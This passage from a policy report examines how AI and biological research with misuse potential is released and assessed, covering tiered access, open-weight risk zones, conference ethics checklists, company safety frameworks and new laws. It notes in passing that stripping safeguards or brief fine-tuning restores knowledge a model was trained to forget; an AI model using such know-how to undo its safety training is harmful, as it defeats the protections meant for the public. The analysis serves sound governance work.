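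The paper is public, but some of the data and software behind it could help people get round the screening. Microsoft and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) therefore set up tiered access to this material, as Carter and Butchello (2026) describe in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, a report for the nonprofit NTI. In an unnamed case study that closely resembles this one, the organisation considered basing access on whether users had a confirmed identity, some link to the life sciences, and a reasonable explanation for their request. Users would also sign an agreement that varied with the material they wanted.

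This release used all three dimensions, and each choice addressed a different part of the path. The researchers delayed publication to give the few companies that could make repairs time to do so. They published the paper so that other scientists could learn of the problem and judge the work. They restricted the data because an adversary could still use it after the repairs, particularly against a company that had not updated its software.

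The screening researchers knew which companies to call. The same approach would have been much less useful for GPT-2, because no small group of companies could have made the public less willing to believe what it reads. For GLM-5.3, too many people would have had to fix their software, because the model can search almost anyone's for flaws.

### Green, yellow and red zones

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by Concordia AI and Z.AI, sorts open models into three zones to help developers decide before release how much caution each model requires.

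| Zone | Judgement | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is broadly acceptable, even from versions that others have stripped of safeguards | Publish the weights, with documentation and some monitoring afterwards |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with extra protection from the developer and the sites that host the model | Release in stages, give access to vetted users, or offer a service while considering whether to release the weights |
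| Red | The model has crossed a "red line", a limit set for a particular danger such as biological threats | Suspend or postpone the release and assess the model again |

Open and closed models differ most in the yellow zone. A company that hosts a fairly dangerous model can make it tolerable by controlling who uses it and how. Once the weights are public, the model's own safety training is almost the only safeguard left. Concordia AI and Z.AI cite research in which training on as few as ten unrelated examples restored dangerous knowledge that developers had tried to make a model forget.

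They therefore recommend a wider safety margin for open weights, meaning that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a hosted one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hosted model could help with 1,000 dangerous requests a year, but its safeguards stop 95 per cent of them, so it helps with 50. If the weights were public and the people making those requests removed the safeguards, the model would help with all 1,000. To help with no more than 50, an open model would have to be incapable of answering the other 95 per cent.

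The margin also has to cover uncertainty. A developer can see how well its safeguards work on its own service and improve them, but it has to guess how long they will last once other people have the model. It also has to judge the model by what a well-funded group could make it do after retraining it. The most durable protection Concordia AI and Z.AI describe is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, since nobody can reactivate knowledge that a model never learned. Even then, a user can supply the missing information in a request.

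Concordia AI and Z.AI also recognise that open models can strengthen defenders, and that a society with good computer security and careful DNA companies can withstand more misuse. They would therefore accept the release of a model in some circumstances and not in others. This is reasonable in principle but difficult to apply to a file that people can download in any country. A developer who judged the risk by conditions at home could expose places with much weaker defences.

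They give no figure for the margin and recommend an overall judgement instead of a separate test for each factor. Two developers could therefore put the same model in different zones, and each has a commercial reason to choose the green zone.

Concordia AI and Z.AI use GLM-5.3 as an example of choosing a suitable release channel, but it also shows a difficulty with the yellow zone, because a staged release that ends with public weights eventually carries their full risk. The early stages are worthwhile if they give defenders time to act, or if the developer is prepared to stop when it finds a problem. By the last stage, the model has to meet the green standard even with its safeguards removed. Two weeks of testing might show that a model already meets that standard, but testing wouldn't make a dangerous model meet it.

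### Tiers that stop short of public weights

An alternative is to keep some models in a middle tier permanently. *Beyond the Binary* contains such a proposal from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels. Most models would remain open. If one of the most capable models exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only researchers who had proved their credentials could download its weights. Others could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a closed environment that doesn't let them copy the weights.

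Medical research already works this way. The UK Biobank, which holds health and genetic data on many volunteers, gives access only to approved researchers who agree to protect the data. Model weights are harder to protect in one respect, because a single leaked copy would give everyone the whole model. A licence that forbids passing the weights on might not help much. According to *Beyond the Binary*, Chinese researchers allegedly used Meta's open models for military purposes even though the licence prohibited it.

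The think tank also accepts that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without them. This is a large concession because part of the case for open weights is that they spread power and scientific opportunity beyond a few rich companies, and those benefits matter most for the most capable models.

### Managed access in biology

Carter and Butchello worked out more detailed tiers for biological AI tools. Their framework, which draws on interviews with developers and biosecurity experts, separates how dangerous a tool is from how much of it a user receives.

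| Risk level of the tool | Who can have the full model | Who can use it as a hosted service |
|---|---|---|
| 1: very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2: low | Identifiable users with a legitimate affiliation | Anyone |
| 3: medium | Such users, if they also have a reason to use the tool | Identifiable users with a legitimate affiliation |
| 4: high | Such users, if they also have a specific project that needs it | Such users, if they also have a reason to use the tool |

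Above the lowest level, the checks for a hosted service are one step lighter than those for the full model, because the host can still watch for unusual requests and keep safeguards in place. The level depends mainly on how much a tool's abilities could aid misuse. New laboratory data, designs unlike anything in nature, and an ability to work across many organisms can raise it. A developer without access to biosecurity experts can use these as rough signs of the level, though Carter and Butchello prefer a proper assessment that also considers who might misuse the tool.

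At level 2, the host might check an email address and an institution's website. At level 3, the host would need better proof of identity, such as a video call or a passport, and some sign that the person works in science. At level 4, the host would also check the project's funding documents or contact a colleague who knows the work.

A developer can also release some parts of a model and withhold others. Someone with the code and the training data can rebuild the model if they can afford the computing, so withholding only the weights does little to prevent misuse unless the model is expensive to train. If the training data is private, a developer can publish the code for reviewers and still control who can rebuild the model by restricting access to the data.

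### The cost of checking people

Having to prove their legitimacy burdens some honest researchers. Employees of a famous university can prove who they are with an email address and a list of publications, but a scientist at a new institute in a poorer country may have neither, although their work may be just as legitimate. Carter and Butchello report that measures of legitimacy are often biased against such people, particularly in the Global South.

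A difference in error rates could have a large effect. In an invented example, 800 honest applicants come from well-known institutions and 200 from elsewhere. The checks wrongly reject 2 per cent of the first group, or 16 people, and 20 per cent of the second, or 40 people. The second group is a fifth of the applicants but receives 71 per cent of the wrongful rejections. A host would need to record who it rejects, and why, to find out the real numbers.

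Some of the people Carter and Butchello consulted called for flexible criteria, free or cheap access for all legitimate users, and human review of applications instead of an automatic filter. However, flexible criteria can also admit an adversary who writes a reasonable explanation, and human reviewers cost money and may be prejudiced.

Vetting also burdens the people who build the tools. Ovadya and Whittlestone noted in 2019 that researchers were deciding whom to trust with their models largely by searching for applicants' names online. A professor with two doctoral students can manage that for a month, but probably not for ten years, by which time the students will have left. The organisation in Carter and Butchello's screening case expected to spend staff time on every applicant and possibly pay legal fees for agreements and export rules. Many journals and funders require open data, so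 a group that restricts access may have to negotiate before it can publish.

Shared platforms could take over much of this work. A hosted service may even reach more scientists than a free download, because users don't need powerful computers or the skill to install the software. AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, is available in both forms. Anyone can use a version of it online, while people with an academic or other non-commercial affiliation can download the weights.

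But who runs the platform affects who joins it. American national laboratories have the computers, lawyers and vetting staff, yet some of Carter and Butchello's interviewees thought foreign scientists could find it difficult to join a platform run by the US government. One added that scientists may hesitate to identify themselves for fear that their research interests will make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation.

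## Who should assess the paths, and how much of the assessment can be published?

The researchers who produce a result usually understand it best, but most of them have never studied fraud rings or spy agencies. Outside assessors may know more about adversaries but less about the method. A company with its own security staff may know about both, but it profits more from some conclusions than from others.

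### What authors write about misuse

In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, began requiring every paper to include a statement of its possible effects on society, good and bad. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected all 1,898 of them. They averaged 169 words. The shortest were just "Not applicable", and the longest, in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, was 4,337 words. About 10 per cent of papers effectively opted out, which the organisers allowed for work with no foreseeable application.

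The word "malicious" appeared 113 times, so at most 6 per cent of the statements used it. Authors can describe misuse in other words, but the count suggests that few wrote much about adversaries. Statements in computer vision papers averaged 166 words, slightly fewer than the rest, despite the field's links to surveillance. Ashurst and colleagues also cite a survey in which most authors had spent less than two hours on their statement and only 16 per cent had asked for outside help.

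Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) read 300 of the statements closely for *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*. Some authors warned that malicious people could use their work for fake news or impersonation. Others described benefits at length and then added a short caveat, for example that any method of this kind might have military uses. Authors often named an area their work might affect without explaining how. One team argued that its method only improved on existing ones and so was unlikely to make misuse easier. This claim about marginal risk depends on what adversaries already have, which a machine-learning team may not know.

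NeurIPS replaced the statements with a checklist in 2021, and other conferences adopted similar forms. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) examines the forms from EMNLP 2025, a large language technology conference. In the main track, 53 per cent of authors dismissed the potential risks of their work. When authors answered "no" to a question, 44.9 per cent of their explanations were poor, often because they were very short or empty. Some authors who dismissed the risks may have been right, since a paper on grammar may have no path to harm worth describing. But readers can't tell from the forms whether an author who answered "no" had considered the question carefully.

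Authors may also have a reason to tick "yes". Jinnath and Zhao cite a study of an earlier checklist, in which papers with more "yes" answers were more likely to be accepted. This may be because careful teams write better papers, but an author in a hurry could conclude that ticking "yes" improves the chance of acceptance.

### Conference rules in 2026

NeurIPS still requires the checklist but not a separate section on social effects. Authors should point out any "direct path to any negative applications", according to the form reprinted in *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026). The conference's handbook (NeurIPS, 2026) adds that models with a high risk of misuse should come with safeguards, such as requiring users to accept a code of conduct, though a fraudster would presumably accept the code and misuse the model anyway.

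At NeurIPS, ordinary reviewers can flag a paper for an ethics review. The ethics reviewers comment on it but can't reject it, although the conference's chairs can in extreme cases. NeurIPS recruits ethics reviewers through an open call and asks each to take up to five papers, mostly within two weeks. At that rate, checking every paper accepted in 2020 once would have taken 380 people. The system therefore depends on ordinary reviewers noticing a danger, and they may know no more about adversaries than the authors do.

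Page limits also affect how much of the assessment a paper can include. NeurIPS counts a discussion of harms towards the limit, so a longer discussion leaves less room for the science. ICML, another leading AI conference, doesn't count the impact statement.

Computer-security conferences have more experience with attackers. Happe and Cito compared the 2026 rules of six of them in *Recognition Without Mitigation*.

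| Conference | Separate ethics section | Weighing of benefits and harms | Steps to reduce harm | Discussion of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security | Required | Required | Required | Conditional or encouraged |
| IEEE S&P | Required | Conditional or encouraged | Conditional or encouraged | No rule |
| ACM CCS | Conditional or encouraged | Conditional or encouraged | Conditional or encouraged | Conditional or encouraged |
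| NDSS | Conditional or encouraged | Required | Conditional or encouraged | No rule |
| IEEE EuroS&P | No rule | Required | No rule | No rule |
| ACM AsiaCCS | No rule | No rule | No rule | No rule |

All six can reject a paper that handles ethics badly, but none requires every author to discuss misuse. USENIX, the strictest, has since relaxed its rules. For 2026, it required an appendix analysing how the work affected different groups of people. Its *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026), for the 2027 conference, only strongly encourages one. The organisers expect most papers to need little ethical analysis and want to save the effort for new or serious risks. That is a sensible use of reviewers' time, provided that somebody recognises the serious cases when a paper has no such appendix.

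Happe and Cito also examined 54 papers that present AI agents for testing computer defences by attacking them. Of these papers, 57 per cent mentioned possible misuse, but only 15 per cent reported a concrete measure against it. By contrast, 91 per cent explained how the researchers had protected their own experiment. Half of the papers came with public code or the instructions given to the AI. Only two pointed out that better models would make the agent more dangerous, although anyone can swap a newer model into an old agent. Most of the papers predate the 2026 rules, so the audit shows what authors did without them and can't show whether the rules help.

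### Review from outside

NeurIPS and USENIX both let authors post a paper online before the conference has judged it. By the time an ethics reviewer objects, adversaries may have had the paper for months.

*ESR* (2021) describes Stanford University's attempt to review projects before they began. Researchers had to satisfy its Ethics and Society Review panel before they could receive money from a major AI funding programme. The panel considered harm to society, whereas ordinary university ethics boards protect the people who take part in a study. In surveys and interviews, 58 per cent of researchers felt that the panel had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to use it again. These are the researchers' own opinions and don't show that the panel prevented any harm, but most conference checklists can't influence a project's design.

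Early review is also limited because, as Whittlestone and Ovadya note, much AI research develops general abilities whose uses are hard to foresee at the start. A panel that approved a proposal for a better image generator might want to review the project again once the generator could depict real people. Ordinary funders don't help much, because their forms emphasise public benefit. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) finds that this gives applicants little incentive to mention harm.

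Life scientists have argued about what to publish for longer than AI researchers have. Partnership on AI, which brings together companies, researchers and campaigners, describes two disputes. In 2012 the journal Nature considered removing parts of a paper on how a dangerous virus could spread among mammals, but eventually published it in full. In 2018 another journal published a paper on making a virus, despite microbiologists' warnings that it could help someone bring back an eradicated disease. Outside experts saw the danger in both cases, but their warnings didn't lead to an agreed way to decide what to publish.

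Biologists have had more success with standard safety levels, which require stricter precautions for riskier laboratory work. Partnership on AI suggests that AI researchers could sort their results in a similar way and publish each level differently. Microbiologists have an easier job, though, because the hazards of a known organism change slowly, while a new AI agent can make a tool dangerous that was harmless a year earlier.

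### Companies as their own judges

Leading AI companies assess their own models under safety policies they wrote themselves. In December 2025 SaferAI, the organisation behind the risk formula described earlier, scored twelve of these policies on 65 criteria. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports a median score of 18 per cent. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent.

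Meta scored 41 per cent and xAI 31 per cent on risk modelling, which means working out how a model could lead to harm. The other ten companies scored between 4 and 29 per cent. Meta lists a threat scenario for each outcome it wants to prevent, and xAI divides a weapons scenario into five steps. No company published how likely or how severe each of its modelled scenarios was. None committed to updating its risk models with what its red-teamers found.

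A high score from SaferAI is weak evidence of safety. SaferAI judged only what the policies promised, against practices that industries such as aviation and nuclear power took decades to develop. xAI came second on risk modelling but last on measures to reduce risk, with 5 per cent. Its policy described no adversary when Zhang read it in April 2026, so a reader can't tell who is supposed to be able to complete its five steps. SaferAI also has a stake in the subject, since it promotes risk modelling and helped to write the policy of G42, which came third overall.

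The scores are also ageing. Anthropic issued a new version of its policy in February 2026, which Stelling and colleagues did not assess.

The larger problem is that a company can change the limits it sets for itself. A draft of xAI's policy contained specific limits on dangerous abilities. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's limits for cyberattacks, and in August it published a final policy without those limits. xAI may have had a good reason for removing them, but outsiders could notice the change only because the draft was public.

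### What the law requires

Two laws now make some of this self-assessment compulsory. The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models could cause harm on a very large scale. A company can show that it complies by signing a Code of Practice and giving its safety framework to the EU's AI Office. The Code requires signatories to develop scenarios for each major risk and model how the harm could happen, which is close to tracing a path to harm.

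California's SB 53 requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish their frameworks, including how they handle models used only inside the company. Stelling and colleagues report that a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it breaks its own framework, though it is unclear what would count as a violation. The fine could encourage companies to make vague promises, which are harder to break. Companies must also describe how they assess catastrophic risks, but they don't have to publish the attack chains they considered.

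Some members of Congress want the federal government to do more of the assessment. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act and the draft SAFE AI Act. All three would set up a regulator within the Commerce Department that could stop the release of a dangerous model, and none would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would station government evaluators inside the companies, where they could presumably see far more than any published framework contains.

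The European and Californian duties fall on the developers of very large models and, with good reason, do not cover most academic publication. A company can file a report before offering a model to millions of people without limiting anyone's freedom to discuss the science. Requiring a mathematician to get permission before publishing a proof would restrict the discussion itself. The United States came close to such a requirement with nuclear weapons information, some of which is secret from the moment anyone produces it. Partnership on AI notes that this policy may be unconstitutional.

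But some paths to harm start outside the big companies. The researchers who found a cheap way to adapt image generators would probably have had no duty under either law, although their method later helped people make fake pictures of thousands of women. The same is true of most university groups that build biological tools. Their main outside checks are funders and journals, whose rules can conflict. Partnership on AI imagines a team that keeps its data private for safety and then has its paper rejected because the conference requires open data.

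### When "misuse" is an excuse

A company that keeps a model private because it fears misuse can also charge for access and hold back its rivals. An observer who sees only the decision can't tell whether the company acted out of caution or for profit. Whittlestone and Ovadya warned in 2019 that laboratories might cite misuse as an excuse to keep advances to themselves. Commercial motives can also favour openness, because a company that gives away a popular tool can gain influence over everyone who builds on it.

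Whittlestone and Ovadya thought that established procedures and institutions could remove much of this danger. In computer security, shared organisations already help manage the disclosure of flaws, so the decision doesn't rest with one company. Partnership on AI suggests a pool of experts who would sign confidentiality agreements and advise on difficult releases. The pool could include security specialists, social scientists, people from affected communities and science-fiction writers.

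Such reviewers could check a company's stated reasons, even though they couldn't know its motives. If a company says it is withholding a model because amateurs would use it for fraud, a reviewer can ask whether amateurs already have something as good, and why the company is also withholding the research paper, which would be of little use to them. If the reasons are sound, it matters less that the decision is also profitable. A company would be easier to believe if it set a date for reconsidering the restriction.

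Outside review works only if the reviewers can report what they find. All twelve companies scored zero on committing not to interfere with the findings of outside evaluators. Review also takes money and time, which a large company can spare more easily than a small laboratory. Compulsory review could therefore strengthen the companies it is meant to restrain. Partnership on AI proposes a quick route for low-risk work, which would help small groups most if somebody else paid for the reviews of high-risk work.

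### The assessment as a hazard

A good account of a path to harm states who could do what, which steps they would need and where they would get stuck. An adversary would find much of that useful. Partnership on AI asks whether people who want to cause harm are short of ideas or of resources. Publishing the idea changes little if they already know what they want to do but lack a laboratory. But if they have the laboratory and haven't thought of the attack, the assessment may be more dangerous than the research it assesses.

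Current procedures mostly ignore the risk that a published assessment could help someone misuse the research. NeurIPS asks authors to point out direct paths to harm in a checklist that appears in the published paper. It also publishes the reviews and discussion of accepted papers, so a reviewer who spells out a misuse there may publicize it. SaferAI gave companies credit for publishing detailed scenarios and did not mark them down for what an adversary might learn from those scenarios.

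But if the whole assessment is secret, nobody outside can find its mistakes. In the laboratory trial with beginners, for example, other researchers found a mistake in the analysis only by going back to the participants' notebooks. A company that made a similar mistake in a secret assessment might release a dangerous model, or withhold a safe one, and never find out.

Organisations use several compromises, and each leaves something unchecked.

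| Practice | What the public can see | What the public has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| General summary | The conclusion and the type of harm | Whether the evidence supports the conclusion |
| Redaction | Most of the document, with gaps | Whether the gaps hide a danger or an embarrassment |
| Full version for a government | Often a summary | Whether officials understood it and acted on it |
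| Outside auditor | The auditor's verdict | Whether the auditor was competent, independent and saw everything |

A summary reveals the least to an adversary, but also to outsiders who want to check the assessment. For example, the biological tools index that RAND is turning into an observatory leaves tools unnamed.

Redaction keeps more of the reasoning, and California's law allows it to protect trade secrets as well as public safety. The law requires companies to describe and justify what they remove, as far as they safely can, but readers still can't tell whether a particular redaction is justified. A skilled reader may also work out the missing part from the rest. Partnership on AI gives the hypothetical example of a student who reconstructs the missing part of a partly published AI system and then announces the result.

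Giving officials the full assessment lets them check the details without making those details public. Under the EU Code, the AI Office receives more than the public does. But governments have interests of their own, which is why many cryptographers distrust the NSA. A regulator with no use for the attack would be a better reader, if it could hire people who understood the assessment.

Auditors could bring that expertise without a government's other interests, though a company that chooses and pays its auditor can look for a lenient one. Companies have promised little so far. When Stelling and colleagues scored companies on having outsiders verify their safeguards against misuse, none got more than 25 per cent. The two that reached that score, OpenAI and G42, left the checks to their own discretion.

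Security conferences already use a small version of the same idea. USENIX lets authors withhold code from the public if an adversary could use it, but asks them to share it with reviewers in confidence where possible and to state in the paper what they are withholding. Readers then know that something is missing and that a few specialists have had the chance to examine it. A conference could do the same with a sensitive account of misuse and, as Partnership on AI suggests, require it for acceptance without publishing it.

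Much of an assessment could safely be public. An adversary gains little from learning that a company assumed attackers would have $1 million, that it set a limit of 50 per cent on a certain test, or that its model scored 40 per cent. An outsider could use those details to object that real groups have more money, or to notice when the limit disappears. Descriptions of the individual steps are more sensitive, and so is the identity of the bottleneck, because an adversary who knows it knows where to spend their effort. Defenders can also use it to decide which step to protect, so the people who guard that step need to know it even if nobody else does.
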